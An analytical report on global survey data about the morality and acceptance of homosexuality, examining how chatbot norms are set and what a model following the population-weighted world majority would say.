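# Global attitudes toward homosexuality and what an AI that followed the world majority would say on LGBTQ questions

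## The question and the terms it needs

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude moral questions, including "Is homosexuality wrong?" Public opinion varies too much between countries to give a chatbot a single answer to repeat. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries about the morality of homosexuality. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026) report in *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* that 5% of adults in Sweden and 96% in Nigeria called it morally unacceptable. A chatbot that answered as most people do in either country would contradict almost every adult in the other. Replying that people disagree would not help much either, because most people within each of these two countries agree with each other.

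One option would be to give the model whatever view most of the world's people hold. Working out what such a model would say about same-sex relationships, gender identity and criminal punishment takes survey data, some arithmetic, and several choices that look technical but change the answer. The result would describe what most people think, which doesn't establish that they are right.

### How a chatbot comes to have norms

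A chatbot's norms are the patterns in what it calls right or wrong, what it treats as open to dispute, and what it declines to help with. They come from the text it was trained on, people's judgements of its answers, and rules its developer wrote.

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which engineers first train to predict which words are likely to come next in a very large body of human writing. They call this stage pre-training and its product a base model. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, a base model only completes text. It does not follow instructions, and it reproduces the patterns in its training material indiscriminately. Given the words "Is homosexuality wrong?", it might continue with a sermon, a forum argument or more questions from a school worksheet. Whatever moral leaning it has at this point depends on who wrote the text and how much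 they wrote, so even a large population has little influence if its members write little online.

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. They first train it on example exchanges that show how an assistant replies. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, people wrote roughly 13,000 of these. Developers then use preference training, which trains the model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Engineers often call this RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

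*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) divides the procedure into four steps. First, human raters compare possible answers by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. Second, if several raters have judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgments. Third, the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, on the results so that it can score any answer. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The mathematics of this last step starts to matter when raters disagree. Some newer techniques skip the reward model and use the comparisons to adjust the language model directly.

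Raters in Stockholm and Lagos would probably choose differently between a draft answer that calls homosexuality a sin and one that says there is nothing wrong with it. A model trained on the Stockholm raters' choices would learn different norms from one trained on the Lagos raters' choices.

How different such a model would be is less certain, because preference training does not fully remove the influence of the original text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Those built on Llama leaned towards "agency", which in psychology roughly means competence and getting things done. Those built on Gemma leaned towards "communion", meaning warmth and ties to other people. The difference remained when the preference data and training procedure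 were identical, and the team traced it to the pre-trained models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research that similarly found later training mostly changed the style of a model's output rather than its substance. Agency and communion are broad themes, so these findings don't directly show how a model would judge homosexuality. Still, replacing one set of raters with another may not remove a model's old leanings.

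Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, which it revised most recently in October 2026 and introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a constitution, which *Claude's Constitution* describes as directly shaping the model's behaviour. Anthropic wrote it as both a statement of ideals and training material. One way to use such a document is to have a language model, instead of human raters, rank possible answers by applying the written principles. Neither company claims that its models always behave as its document describes.

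OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a more intelligent model would still need such rules. A capable model can often find the right answer in mathematics without detailed guidance, but the company writes that in ethics there is often "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". It adds that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make, so someone has to make that judgement.

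### Whose judgement

A model has majority-weighted norms if its norms follow what most people in a chosen population think, with each person counted equally. The population could be the users of a product or the citizens of one country. For a world majority, it is everyone, or at least every adult, since Pew and similar organisations usually interview adults. One Swede counts as much as one Nigerian, regardless of expertise, wealth or time spent online, so a country of 200 million people has twenty times the weight of a country of ten million.

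The definition leaves open how the majority's view gets into the model. A developer could train the model on the preferences of a globally representative sample of raters, or write a survey result into the model's rules.

Using human raters is not enough by itself, Coyne explains, because raters can serve different purposes. In some projects they extend the developer's own views to cases the developer has no time to judge, so the developer may overrule them at will. InstructGPT was trained this way. Its developers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they selected raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them, with 75% as a soft cut-off. In a project the same year, researchers at Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. That freed the raters from the developer's opinion, but it did not make them a representative sample of any population.

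Raters can also act with authority as representatives of the public, but only if the developer selects them at random or as a representative sample and agrees in advance to treat their verdicts as more than advice. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" and takes majority rule as its default way of settling disagreements. Majority-weighted norms need something close to this arrangement. A poll alone is not enough, because it only provides evidence of what a community believes, and the developer can still act against that evidence.

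That last case is one of developer-chosen norms, where the company decides, though it may consult widely first. OpenAI reports that public feedback has led to many changes in the Model Spec, and it is investing in more ways to collect such feedback. But its own staff approve the final text, so the norms remain the developer's. Coyne warns that if a company presents its raters as independent judges or as the public's representatives while it keeps control of the outcome, responsibility for the model's answers appears to shift away from the company, even though the company still holds most of it.

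The other alternative is to let norms vary by country, so that the same question gets one answer in Stockholm and another in Lagos. Both cities get the same answer under majority-weighted norms for the world, and usually under developer-chosen norms.

Norms that vary by country can follow the opinion of a national majority, the national law, or the wishes of a government. A national version, meaning a model or chatbot adapted to one country's language, law or official values, may involve any of these. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, built around the local curriculum. In OpenAI's consumer products, localisation may affect language or tone but may not change the substance or balance of the facts. Where the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the reply must note the omission.

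A planned version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates shows how far adapting a chatbot to a country can be from following its public opinion. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version for UAE*, reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati AI group, on a ChatGPT for the country's government to use. One person who worked on the project told him that the UAE hoped for a chatbot whose political line matched the monarchy's. The global version would stay available there, with limits where Emirati law prohibits certain content. Albergotti also gave a hypothetical example from a different country, one that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asked about gay rights might be told that the request violates the law. The chatbot would then be withholding an answer, without saying that homosexuality is wrong or taking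 public opinion into account.

### Four questions that people run together

"Is homosexuality wrong?" is a moral question. People arguing about it can easily shift to whether society should accept homosexuality, whether the law should punish it, or what the law is. A person can answer these questions differently without contradiction, so a majority on one doesn't establish a majority on another.

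Pew asked respondents whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, or not a moral issue. People who chose the third answer think morality doesn't apply to the question, just as most people would think it doesn't apply to being left-handed. If a chatbot answers only "no" to "Is homosexuality wrong?", its answer doesn't distinguish this view from the view that homosexuality is morally acceptable.

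Acceptance is a question about how other people should behave. Pew has asked Americans about it separately, and the possible answers in Pew Research Center's *Views about homosexuality* are that homosexuality should be accepted, that it should be discouraged, or neither or both equally. Acceptance can differ from moral approval, as Roman Catholic teaching shows. Pew notes in an analysis of its own question wording that the Catechism of the Catholic Church condemns unjust discrimination against lesbian and gay people and calls for accepting them with respect. The Catechism also places homosexual acts among the "sins gravely contrary to chastity". A Catholic who follows both passages could tell interviewers both that homosexual acts are morally unacceptable and that society should accept gay people.

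Supporting punishment for homosexuality goes further than disapproving of it. Plenty of people think it is wrong to cheat on a husband or wife but would not want the police involved. Disapproval of homosexuality may well go together with support for punishing it, but we need surveys about punishment to find out how closely. The punishment the interviewer names also matters, since someone might support a fine but not a prison term.

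The law, by contrast, is a matter of fact. Criminalisation means laws that make consensual same-sex acts between adults a crime. A state that refuses to register same-sex marriages or restricts publications on LGBTQ subjects does not criminalise homosexuality by doing so. A model should give the same answer about what the law is, however its norms are set. A traveller who asks whether same-sex acts are legal in a certain country needs to know the law there, and a model that replied with the majority's opinion would misinform that traveller, perhaps dangerously. The opposite mistake is to answer "Is it wrong?" with "It is illegal in your country", which may be true but does not answer the moral question.

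### Orientation, identity and the word "homosexuality"

The abbreviation LGBTQ (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer) covers both sexual orientation and gender identity. Sexual orientation is the pattern of a person's attraction to people of the same sex, the other sex, both or neither. Lesbian, gay and bisexual are words for orientations. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or neither, and transgender describes people whose gender identity differs from the sex recorded at their birth. Neither orientation nor gender identity determines the other, so a transgender woman, who was recorded as male at birth, may be attracted to men, women or both.

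A survey about homosexuality doesn't measure what a majority thinks about gender identity, so answering that question requires separate data. A public could accept gay couples but oppose letting people change the sex on their documents, or the other way round.

The word "homosexuality" can refer to an orientation or to sexual acts, and some religious traditions judge the two differently. Pew Research Center tested whether this ambiguity affects survey results. In May 2025 it randomly divided 8,937 American adults into two groups and asked one about the morality of "homosexuality" and the other about "homosexual behavior". The two groups' answers showed no statistically significant difference, overall or within any religious or demographic group. The gap was fairly wide among Hispanic Catholics, but each group included fewer than 200 of them, too few for Pew to tell whether the difference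 was real or due to chance. The experiment covered only the United States, so it does not show how people in Indonesia or Nigeria, answering in other languages, understand the term.

Pew concedes that both wordings may sound outdated. Researchers could ask instead about "a sexual relationship" with "a person of the same sex", but nobody knows yet whether the answers would be comparable with those from past decades. Pew advises more experiments before anyone changes a question that tracks a long trend. Reporting an answer about "homosexuality" as an answer about "gay people" or "same-sex couples" would also misstate what respondents were asked, so this report keeps the older word wherever a survey used it.

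To reach a majority-weighted answer, this report first covers how to choose the survey data, weight the countries into one world figure and turn a divided public into a single reply. It then covers criminal punishment, marriage and gender identity. Next it looks at tests of what current models say and at who sets their answers. Whether the majority should decide at all comes last, because that question is easier to judge once the majority's answers are known.

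## Choosing the survey data

Any figure for world opinion has to come from national surveys, and the main international programmes ask about homosexuality in different ways. Pew has asked whether it is morally acceptable and whether society should accept it. The World Values Survey, an academic project that began in 1981, asks whether it is justifiable and whether people would object to homosexual neighbours. The choice of measure greatly affects how countries compare. Depending on how the same World Values Survey answers are read, South Koreans look as disapproving as Iranians or less disapproving than Thais.

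### Pew's questions on morality and acceptance

Evans and colleagues drew Pew's 2025 figures from interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April, and from the American survey of May 2025 that also tested the word "homosexuality". Respondents judged nine kinds of behaviour, including gambling, divorce and drinking alcohol, and could call each one "not a moral issue". The American version used "morally wrong" instead of "morally unacceptable".

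Many people may choose "not a moral issue" when a survey offers that option. According to The Advocate, an American LGBTQ magazine, 39% of Americans called homosexuality wrong, 23% called it acceptable, and 37% said it was not a moral issue. Counting everyone outside the 39% as approving would overstate approval.

Pew had asked 38,426 people in 34 countries a different question between 13 May and 2 October 2019. Interviewers read out two statements, "Homosexuality should be accepted by society" and "Homosexuality should not be accepted by society", and asked which was closer to the person's own view. Interviewers offered no middle answer, but people could volunteer that they didn't know or refuse to reply (Poushter and Kent, 2020, *The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists*). Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2020) lists how many people in each country did so.

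| Country | Morally unacceptable, 2025 | Should not be accepted, 2019 | No answer, 2019 | Interviews in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 96% | 91% | 2% | In person |
| Indonesia | 93% | 80% | 11% | In person |
| Kenya | 80% | 83% | 3% | In person |
| Turkey | 80% | 57% | 18% | In person |
| India | 59% | 37% | 26% | In person |
| South Korea | 56% | 53% | 3% | Phone |
| South Africa | 49% | 38% | 8% | In person |
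| Israel | 47% | 45% | 8% | In person |
| United States | 39% | 21% | 7% | Survey panel |
| Brazil | 28% | 23% | 10% | In person |
| Japan | 21% | 22% | 10% | Phone |
| United Kingdom | 16% | 11% | 4% | Phone |
| Sweden | 5% | 5% | 2% | Phone |

The first six countries in the table are the only ones of the 25 where a majority called homosexuality morally unacceptable in 2025. The two questions gave similar results in the most and least accepting countries, but the results differed by more than 20 points in Turkey and India. Only the 2025 question produced a majority in India, where 59% called homosexuality morally unacceptable. In 2019, the Indian public split evenly, 37% to 37%, over whether society should accept it.

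Some of that gap may come from the six years between the surveys and from the quarter of Indian respondents who gave no answer in 2019. Some probably also comes from people who think homosexuality is wrong but that society should still accept it. The published figures don't separate these explanations. Because India's population is so large, the choice of survey question partly determines what the world majority appears to believe.

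### The World Values Survey

Neither Pew survey covered China, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Iran or Egypt. The World Values Survey included all five in its latest complete wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered around 90 countries. Together with its partner, the European Values Study, it has the widest coverage of any source on this subject.

The survey's main question uses a justifiability scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Respondents hold a card showing the scale and rate a series of items, including homosexuality. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) reproduces the wording, in which respondents say whether each item "can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between".

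Only the two ends of the scale have labels, so anyone reporting the results must decide where disapproval starts. King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) treats 1 to 3 as "not justifiable", 4 to 7 as "maybe justifiable" and 8 to 10 as "justifiable". Our World in Data counts everyone who answered 1 to 4 as thinking homosexuality is never or rarely justified. A person who answers 4 therefore counts as undecided in the first publication and disapproving in the second. Other writers report only the people who chose 1.

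The second question asks people to look at a list of groups, including "homosexuals", and "mention any that you would not like to have as neighbors" (Our World in Data, *Neighbors being homosexuals*, 2025). Equaldex, a website that compiles laws and opinion surveys on LGBTQ subjects, has the results for 88 places.

South Korea shows how much these decisions matter. The table below compares it with three other countries, using counts from the data files that the World Values Survey published for South Korea (2024), Kenya (2023), Thailand (2024) and Pakistan (2024). The first three rows are raw counts of respondents, not weighted to match the population.

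| Answer | South Korea | Kenya | Thailand | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "never justifiable" | 24% | 50% | 29% | 77% |
| 1 to 4 | 73% | 73% | 57% | 91% |
| 8 to 10 | 3% | 10% | 21% | 3% |
| Would not want homosexual neighbours | 80% | 73% | 36% | 41% |

Of the four countries, South Korea has the smallest share of people who chose 1. If 1 to 4 counts as disapproval, it ties with Kenya. If only 8 to 10 counts as approval, its approval rate is below Kenya's and level with Pakistan's. The rankings differ because South Koreans avoided the ends of the scale, especially the top, with only eight of 1,245 people choosing 9 or 10. The choice of cutoff can therefore make a country where most people choose 2, 3 or 4 look tolerant, if only the 1s are counted, or hostile, if only answers of 8 and above are.

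South Korea's place in the wider rankings varies about as much. It tied for 22nd of 34 countries on acceptance in Pew's 2019 survey. In the King's College comparison of 23 countries, it ties with Iran for third-lowest. On the question about neighbours, it ranks 79th of 88, just above Morocco, while Pakistan ranks 49th.

It is hard to believe that Pakistanis are twice as comfortable with gay people as South Koreans are, given that 77% of Pakistani respondents chose the lowest point on the scale. The neighbours question may work poorly there because it counts anyone who doesn't mention homosexuals as tolerant, including someone who names drug users and heavy drinkers and then stops. The question is a useful measure of social distance where people go through the whole list carefully, but it is weak evidence of whether people think homosexuality is wrong.

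In 2019, 73% of Filipinos told Pew that society should accept homosexuality, a higher share than in Japan, and only 18% objected to homosexual neighbours. But just 19% placed homosexuality at 8 to 10 on the justifiability scale, compared with 44% of Japanese. Many Filipinos seem to share the Catholic Catechism's position of accepting gay people without approving of homosexual acts. A model would therefore describe the Philippines as one of the friendlier countries in Asia if it were built on the acceptance question, but not if it were built on the justifiability scale.

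### Africa and the Middle East

Pew's 2025 survey included only five countries in Africa and the Middle East: Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. Afrobarometer, a research network that surveys opinion across Africa, fills some of the gap. It asks how people would feel about having homosexuals as neighbours and, unlike the World Values Survey, offers an explicit "would not care" option.

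In Afrobarometer's seventh round, 70% of 45,823 people in 34 countries said they would strongly dislike having homosexual neighbours, 7% would somewhat dislike it, 14% would not care, and 6% would like it. These percentages, from the copy of the data in the World Bank library, are also based on raw counts. Answers varied by country. In the ninth round, 47% in Eswatini said they would strongly dislike it and 33% would not care. In Morocco, 74% would strongly dislike it and 11% would somewhat dislike it. That total of 85% is close to the 80% of Moroccans who named homosexuals as unwanted neighbours in the World Values Survey, so the two projects support each other on Morocco despite their different answer options.

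Arab Barometer, a similar network for the Arab world, is less useful. It interviewed 25,407 people in ten countries and the Palestinian territories between late 2018 and spring 2019. Equaldex's *Acceptance of homosexuality (Arab countries)* points out that the BBC published the answers about homosexuality for only six of the countries and the Palestinian territories. The BBC did not print the exact question, and it gave only the share who said yes, so readers cannot tell people who said no from people who would not answer.

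Pew's 2019 survey has more reliable data for two Arab countries. In Lebanon 13% said society should accept homosexuality and 85% said it should not. In Tunisia the figures were 9% and 72%, with 18% giving no answer. Opposition again appears lower on the neighbours question, with 48% in Lebanon and 55% in Tunisia objecting to homosexual neighbours, though the share reached 84% in Egypt and 94% in Jordan.

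### Differences within countries

National figures hide some very large disagreements between age groups, and Pew found the largest in South Korea. In 2019, 79% of South Koreans aged 18 to 29 said society should accept homosexuality, against 23% of those aged 50 and over. In Japan the figures were 92% and 56%. Younger adults were significantly more accepting in 22 of the 34 countries. A developer who sampled too many young South Koreans would find a large majority for acceptance, when the national majority is against it.

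Women tend to be more accepting than men. In 2019, the difference was significant in only 12 of the 34 countries, but women were more accepting in all 12. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in many countries in 2025. The difference was largest in Greece, where 40% of men and 20% of women called homosexuality morally unacceptable.

How important religion is to a person predicts their acceptance of homosexuality better than their sex does. In 25 of the 34 countries, people who called religion very important in their lives were less accepting than everyone else. Among Israelis, 22% of those who called religion very important were accepting, compared with 62% of the rest. Among South Koreans, the shares were 13% and 51%. Views also differ by denomination. In 2025, 59% of American Protestants called homosexuality wrong, compared with 34% of Catholics.

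More educated people were more accepting in most of the countries that Pew surveyed in 2019. In Greece, 72% of people with education beyond secondary school accepted homosexuality, compared with 42% of the rest. The size of the gap can't be compared across all countries, because Pew defined "more educated" differently in different countries. In India, Kenya, Nigeria and eight others, anyone who had finished secondary school counted as more educated.

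These divisions are all much smaller than the differences between countries. Even among Lebanese who do not consider religion very important, only 19% accept homosexuality, compared with 10% of those who do. Poushter and Kent also found a strong correlation (0.71) between a country's acceptance and its income per person. Going by these figures, a developer who surveyed only young graduates in every country would get more tolerant answers, but would still find Nigeria and Sweden far apart.

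### Which way opinion is moving

The share of South Africans who called homosexuality morally unacceptable fell from 62% in 2013 to 49% in 2025, according to MambaOnline's *Almost Half of South Africans Believe Homosexuality Is Morally Wrong*. Pew's other question shows a similar change, with acceptance at 33% in 2002, 32% in 2013 and 54% in 2019. A majority-weighted model trained on the 2013 figures would have told South Africans that homosexuality is wrong, which was no longer the majority view by 2025.

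Every survey series in South Korea shows growing tolerance, but at different speeds. *What's Behind South Korea's Persistent LGBT Intolerance?* (Rich, 2019) reports that the share calling homosexuality "never justifiable" fell from almost 53% in 2001 to 42% in 2010. By 2017–18 it was 24%. The Korea Institute of Public Administration, using its own question, found that the share who said they could not accept homosexuals fell from 62% in 2013 to 49% in 2018, including an eight-point drop in the final year (*More Koreans embrace homosexuality?*, The Korea Times, 2019). Pew recorded a slower change, from 59% against acceptance in 2013 to 53% in 2019.

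The share of Kenyans who favoured acceptance rose from 1% in 2002 to 14% in 2019. Acceptance fell from 21% to 13% in Lebanon and from 22% to 14% in Russia. The justifiability scale shows the same trend in Russia. In Our World in Data's *Hostility toward homosexuality remains common in many of the world's largest countries*, the share of Russians answering 1 to 4 rises from 71% in the wave that ended in 2004 to 75% in the wave that ended in 2022.

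India is more puzzling. On the same scale, disapproval there rose from 52% to 65%, but Pew found that acceptance also rose, from 15% in the winter of 2013–14 to 37% in 2019. The periods only partly overlap, so opinion could have hardened and then softened. Or Indians may have become more willing to tolerate homosexuality even though more of them consider it wrong. Their moral views have hardened on at least one other subject, divorce, which 65% called morally wrong in the second of Pew's two surveys on morality, up from 53% in the first. Neither series is obviously mistaken, so it would be rash to forecast Indian opinion from only one of them.

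The United States has a smaller version of the same split. The share of Americans who accepted homosexuality rose from 60% in 2013 to 72% in 2019, but about the same share called it wrong in 2025 as in 2013.

Attitudes in Pakistan have barely changed. In World Values Survey (2021) data, the average answer was about 1.6 out of 10 in both 2012 and 2018. Our World in Data shows disapproval falling from 100% to 91% over the two decades, but a result of 100% is odd enough to be doubtful.

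The data from 2017 to 2022 are the latest that cover most of the world, and they are probably out of date in countries where attitudes are changing fast. The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to finish in 2026, but comparable results have so far appeared only for Greece. diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* (2026) reports on 1,200 people surveyed at home or through an online panel in spring 2025. The Greek average for homosexuality was 6.4 out of 10, and the share who would not want homosexual neighbours had dropped from one in three in 2017 to 19%. The European Values Study began fieldwork only in December 2025, with most countries following during 2026 (European Values Study, *Survey 2026*).

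### Whether people answer honestly

Surveys exaggerate the difference between Nigerian and Swedish attitudes toward homosexuality if people in both countries hide unpopular views from interviewers. A Nigerian who sees nothing wrong with homosexuality has good reason not to tell a stranger at the door, and a Swede who disapproves of it may also keep quiet.

Researchers can test for this with a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. They split a sample at random into two groups. One group sees, for example, four harmless statements and says how many are true, but not which ones. The other group does the same with those four statements plus a sensitive one. If the first group's average is 2.0 and the second's is 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

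Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2017) tried this online with about 2,500 Americans in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment Are Substantially Underestimated*. Hiding individual answers raised the share who disapproved of having an openly gay manager by 67% compared with direct questions, and the share who thought employers should be free to discriminate by 71%. These are relative increases, so a 67% rise would take a share of 10% to about 17%. The share who said they were not heterosexual also rose, by 65%, so some participants were evidently withholding both kinds of answer when asked directly, even on a private computer screen.

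The sample was large but not nationally representative, and other research suggests a different conclusion. *Are Survey Respondents Lying about Their Support for Same-Sex Marriage?* (Lax, Phillips and Stollwerk, 2016) used a list experiment in a national American survey and found no overall sign that people were overstating their support. Honesty may depend on the question, and people may be more guarded when asked about having a gay boss than about a change in the law.

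Both experiments took place in the United States, so they can't be used to estimate the error in Nigeria or Indonesia. But for Nigeria's apparent majority to be false, 46 of every 100 adults would have to be hiding their real opinion, which is very hard to believe. In South Korea the figure is only about six in every 100, and in India nine. We can therefore be confident which side has the majority in countries where opinion is lopsided, but much less so where it is closely divided.

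The way interviewers reach people may also affect the answers. Pew interviewed people in person in five of the six countries where a majority called homosexuality unacceptable, and by telephone in almost all of Europe. It also interviewed in person in Argentina and Mexico, where only 19% and 24% called it unacceptable, so the method alone doesn't explain the contrast. But because the method varies with the country, the published results don't show how much difference the method makes. Pew also switched from visits to telephone calls in Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland between 2019 and 2025. In South Korea, Pew telephones people while the World Values Survey interviews them in person (World Database of Happiness 2021).

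Translation adds another source of error. Pew kept the word "homosexuality" partly because it translates easily, and its interviewers gave no guidance on what the word covers. The World Values Survey has its questionnaire translated, often has a second translator turn it back into English as a check, and tests it on a few people in most countries. These steps catch wrong words but are less likely to catch subtle differences in meaning, such as a translation of "justifiable" that sounds closer to "excusable" than to "right".

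Some national surveys leave out the question on homosexuality. The World Values Survey lets a national team drop up to 12 questions with approval from its executive committee. Its 1997 file for Pakistan (World Values Survey 2021) covers 733 people and contains no valid answers on homosexuality. Egypt appears in the King's College charts on divorce and abortion but not in the chart on homosexuality. The published material does not explain either gap. If teams tend to drop the question where it is most sensitive, the countries with data will be somewhat more tolerant than those without, and any average will overstate tolerance.

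### Matching the data to the question

Pew's 2025 question is the best match for a chatbot that must answer "Is homosexuality wrong?" It is directly about morality, it is recent, and respondents can answer that morality does not apply. The acceptance and neighbours questions measure other things, so a developer should not use them to fill gaps in the moral data.

The justifiability scale is a better substitute, based on four countries with figures from both sources. In Indonesia, 93% answered 1 to 4 on the scale, and 93% answered "morally unacceptable" in Pew's survey. The corresponding figures are 65% and 59% in India, 73% and 80% in Kenya, and 73% and 56% in South Korea. The gap is 17 points in South Korea and at most seven in the other three, and both measures show a majority in all four countries.

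The scale can show with some confidence that most Pakistanis (91%) and most Russians (75%) think homosexuality is wrong. It is too imprecise to show this for Thailand, where 57% answered 1 to 4, because an error as large as South Korea's would reverse the result.

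## Weighting countries into one world figure

Pew's 2025 survey measured the share of people in each of 25 countries who call homosexuality morally unacceptable, but a model that follows the world majority would require a single figure. The usual ways of combining the national figures give different answers on whether most people condemn homosexuality. The median is 28% and the plain average is 35%, but weighting countries by population gives 52%.

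A world figure combines country percentages into one. Country weighting counts every country equally, as the median and the plain average do. Population weighting counts every person equally, so majority-weighted norms require it.

### The calculation

Let n be a country's population and p the share of its adults who called homosexuality morally unacceptable. The world figure W is then:

W = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + n₂₅p₂₅) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₂₅)

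The percentages come from Evans and colleagues, and the populations are 2025 estimates from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. India has 1,463.9 million people, and 59% of its adults disapproved, so it adds 863.7 million to the top of the fraction. All 25 countries together add 1,862.8 million, out of a combined population of 3,600.7 million, which gives 51.7%.

| Country | Population (millions) | Share of the weight | Morally unacceptable | Points added to the world figure |
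|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,463.9 | 40.7% | 59% | 24.0 |
| United States | 347.3 | 9.6% | 39% | 3.8 |
| Indonesia | 285.7 | 7.9% | 93% | 7.4 |
| Nigeria | 237.5 | 6.6% | 96% | 6.3 |
| Brazil | 212.8 | 5.9% | 28% | 1.7 |
| The other 20 | 1,053.5 | 29.3% | 29% | 8.6 |

India, Indonesia and Nigeria account for almost three quarters of the disapproval. Leaving out any one of them turns the majority into a minority, at 47% without India, 48% without Indonesia and 49% without Nigeria. Leaving out either the United States or Brazil raises the figure to 53%. Sweden, Greece, Hungary and Israel have about ten million people each, and if opinion reversed in all four, the result would change by less than one point.

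The same formula gives weighted totals for the other answers in Pew Research Center's full results. About 20% called homosexuality morally acceptable, another 20% said it was not a moral issue, and the remaining 8% said it depends on the situation or gave no answer. People who condemn homosexuality therefore outnumber those who call it morally acceptable by more than two to one, but they barely outnumber everyone else combined.

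### Counting countries instead of people

There is a reasonable case for giving every country equal weight. The United Nations General Assembly gives each state one vote, and a developer might not want two or three giant countries to settle a moral question for everybody else. But equal weighting has a serious drawback, because one Swede would count as much as 137 Indians.

Country-weighted figures also depend heavily on which countries the pollster surveyed. Pew asked the same moral question in 40 countries in 2013 and early 2014, and the University of Southern California's Center on Public Diplomacy gives the median as 59% unacceptable. By 2025 the median was 28%. Comparing the two medians directly could overstate how much world opinion changed over those twelve years.

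Most of that change came from the list of countries. In the 22 countries Pew surveyed both times, the median fell from about 40% to 28%. The rest of the drop, roughly 20 points, came from leaving out places such as Egypt, Ghana, Jordan, Pakistan and Uganda. The population-weighted figure depends much less on which countries are included. Pew Research Center's *Morality Interactive Topline Results* (2014) lists the older percentages by country. Weighted by today's populations, they give a world figure of 61% for all 40 countries and 57% for the 22. Opinion in those 22 countries then changed modestly, bringing their figure down to 52% by 2025.

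### How much depends on India

India has two fifths of the weight, so an error in its figure alone could bring the world figure below half. That would happen if India's true figure were under 54.7% rather than 59%.

Sampling error alone probably isn't that large. Pew interviewed 3,545 people in India, more than three times as many as in most of the other countries. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Face-to-face surveys usually interview people in clusters, such as several households in one village, which widens the margin. But the margin would have to be more than two and a half times as wide to reach 54.7%.

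A change of opinion in India could bring the world figure below half, though. In the winter of 2013–14, 67% of Indians called homosexuality morally unacceptable, and disapproval on Pew's moral question has since fallen by eight points, although it rose on the justifiability scale. Another eight-point fall would bring the world figure down to about 48% if nothing changed elsewhere.

India also had an unusually high share of people who gave no answer, at 14%, compared with at most 6% in any other country. The 52% world figure counts them as not condemning homosexuality. Dropping non-answers in every country raises the share who condemn it from 59% to 69% in India and from 52% to 56% worldwide. Both world figures are legitimate, but the 56% covers only people who were willing to answer. Using it for everyone amounts to assuming that Indians who gave no answer would split the same way as those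 who did. The 52% is safer for a claim about what most people think.

### The conflicting figures for China

Pew did not survey China in 2025. If we added China to the 25 countries, its 1,416 million people would account for 28% of the weight, nearly as much as India's. The available Chinese figures are old, based on a different question, or drawn from a sample that may not represent the country.

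The most hostile result is from the World Values Survey. In its 2017–2022 wave, 83% of Chinese respondents placed homosexuality between 1 and 4 on the justifiability scale, according to Our World in Data, down from 87% in the wave that ended in 2004. Equaldex's *Acceptance of homosexuals as neighbors* reports that 71% in the same survey named homosexuals as unwanted neighbours.

Pew Research Center's *The Global Divide on Homosexuality* (2013) found less hostility, with 57% of Chinese respondents saying society should not accept homosexuality and 21% saying it should. When asked whether homosexuality was morally acceptable, 61% said it was unacceptable, 13% said it was acceptable and 17% said it was not a moral issue.

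A more recent survey points the other way. The Williams Institute's *Positive Attitudes Toward LGBTQ People in Mainland China* (2024), from a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that 53% agreed that society should accept LGBTQ people. The 53% includes only those who chose plain "agree", and respondents could also choose "somewhat agree", "somewhat disagree" or "disagree". Outright opposition must therefore have been below 47%, possibly well below. The institute's summary, *Over half of Chinese people surveyed say LGBTQ people should be accepted*, reports that 62% agreed and 34% somewhat agreed that LGBTQ people should be treated fairly at work, so hardly anyone was opposed.

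Adding China to the calculation at each of these levels gives the following world figures.

| Chinese figure used | Question behind it | World figure |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 1 to 4 on the justifiability scale, 2017–2022 | 61% |
| 61% | Morally unacceptable, 2013 | 54% |
| 57% | Society should not accept homosexuality, 2013 | 53% |
| 45% | Assumed, slightly below the Williams Institute's ceiling of 47% | 49.8% |

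The majority disappears if China's figure is below about 46%, so the choice among surveys of China could produce anything from a comfortable majority to no majority.

Only the 61% row uses the question Pew asked everywhere else. The other rows mix questions, which can mislead. In South Korea, the justifiability scale gave a figure 17 points higher than Pew's moral question did. If the gap is the same in China, its 83% corresponds to about 66% on Pew's question, and the world figure would be 56% instead of 61%. That adjustment would also bring the World Values Survey result fairly close to what Pew found in 2013. The acceptance question probably gives too low a figure.

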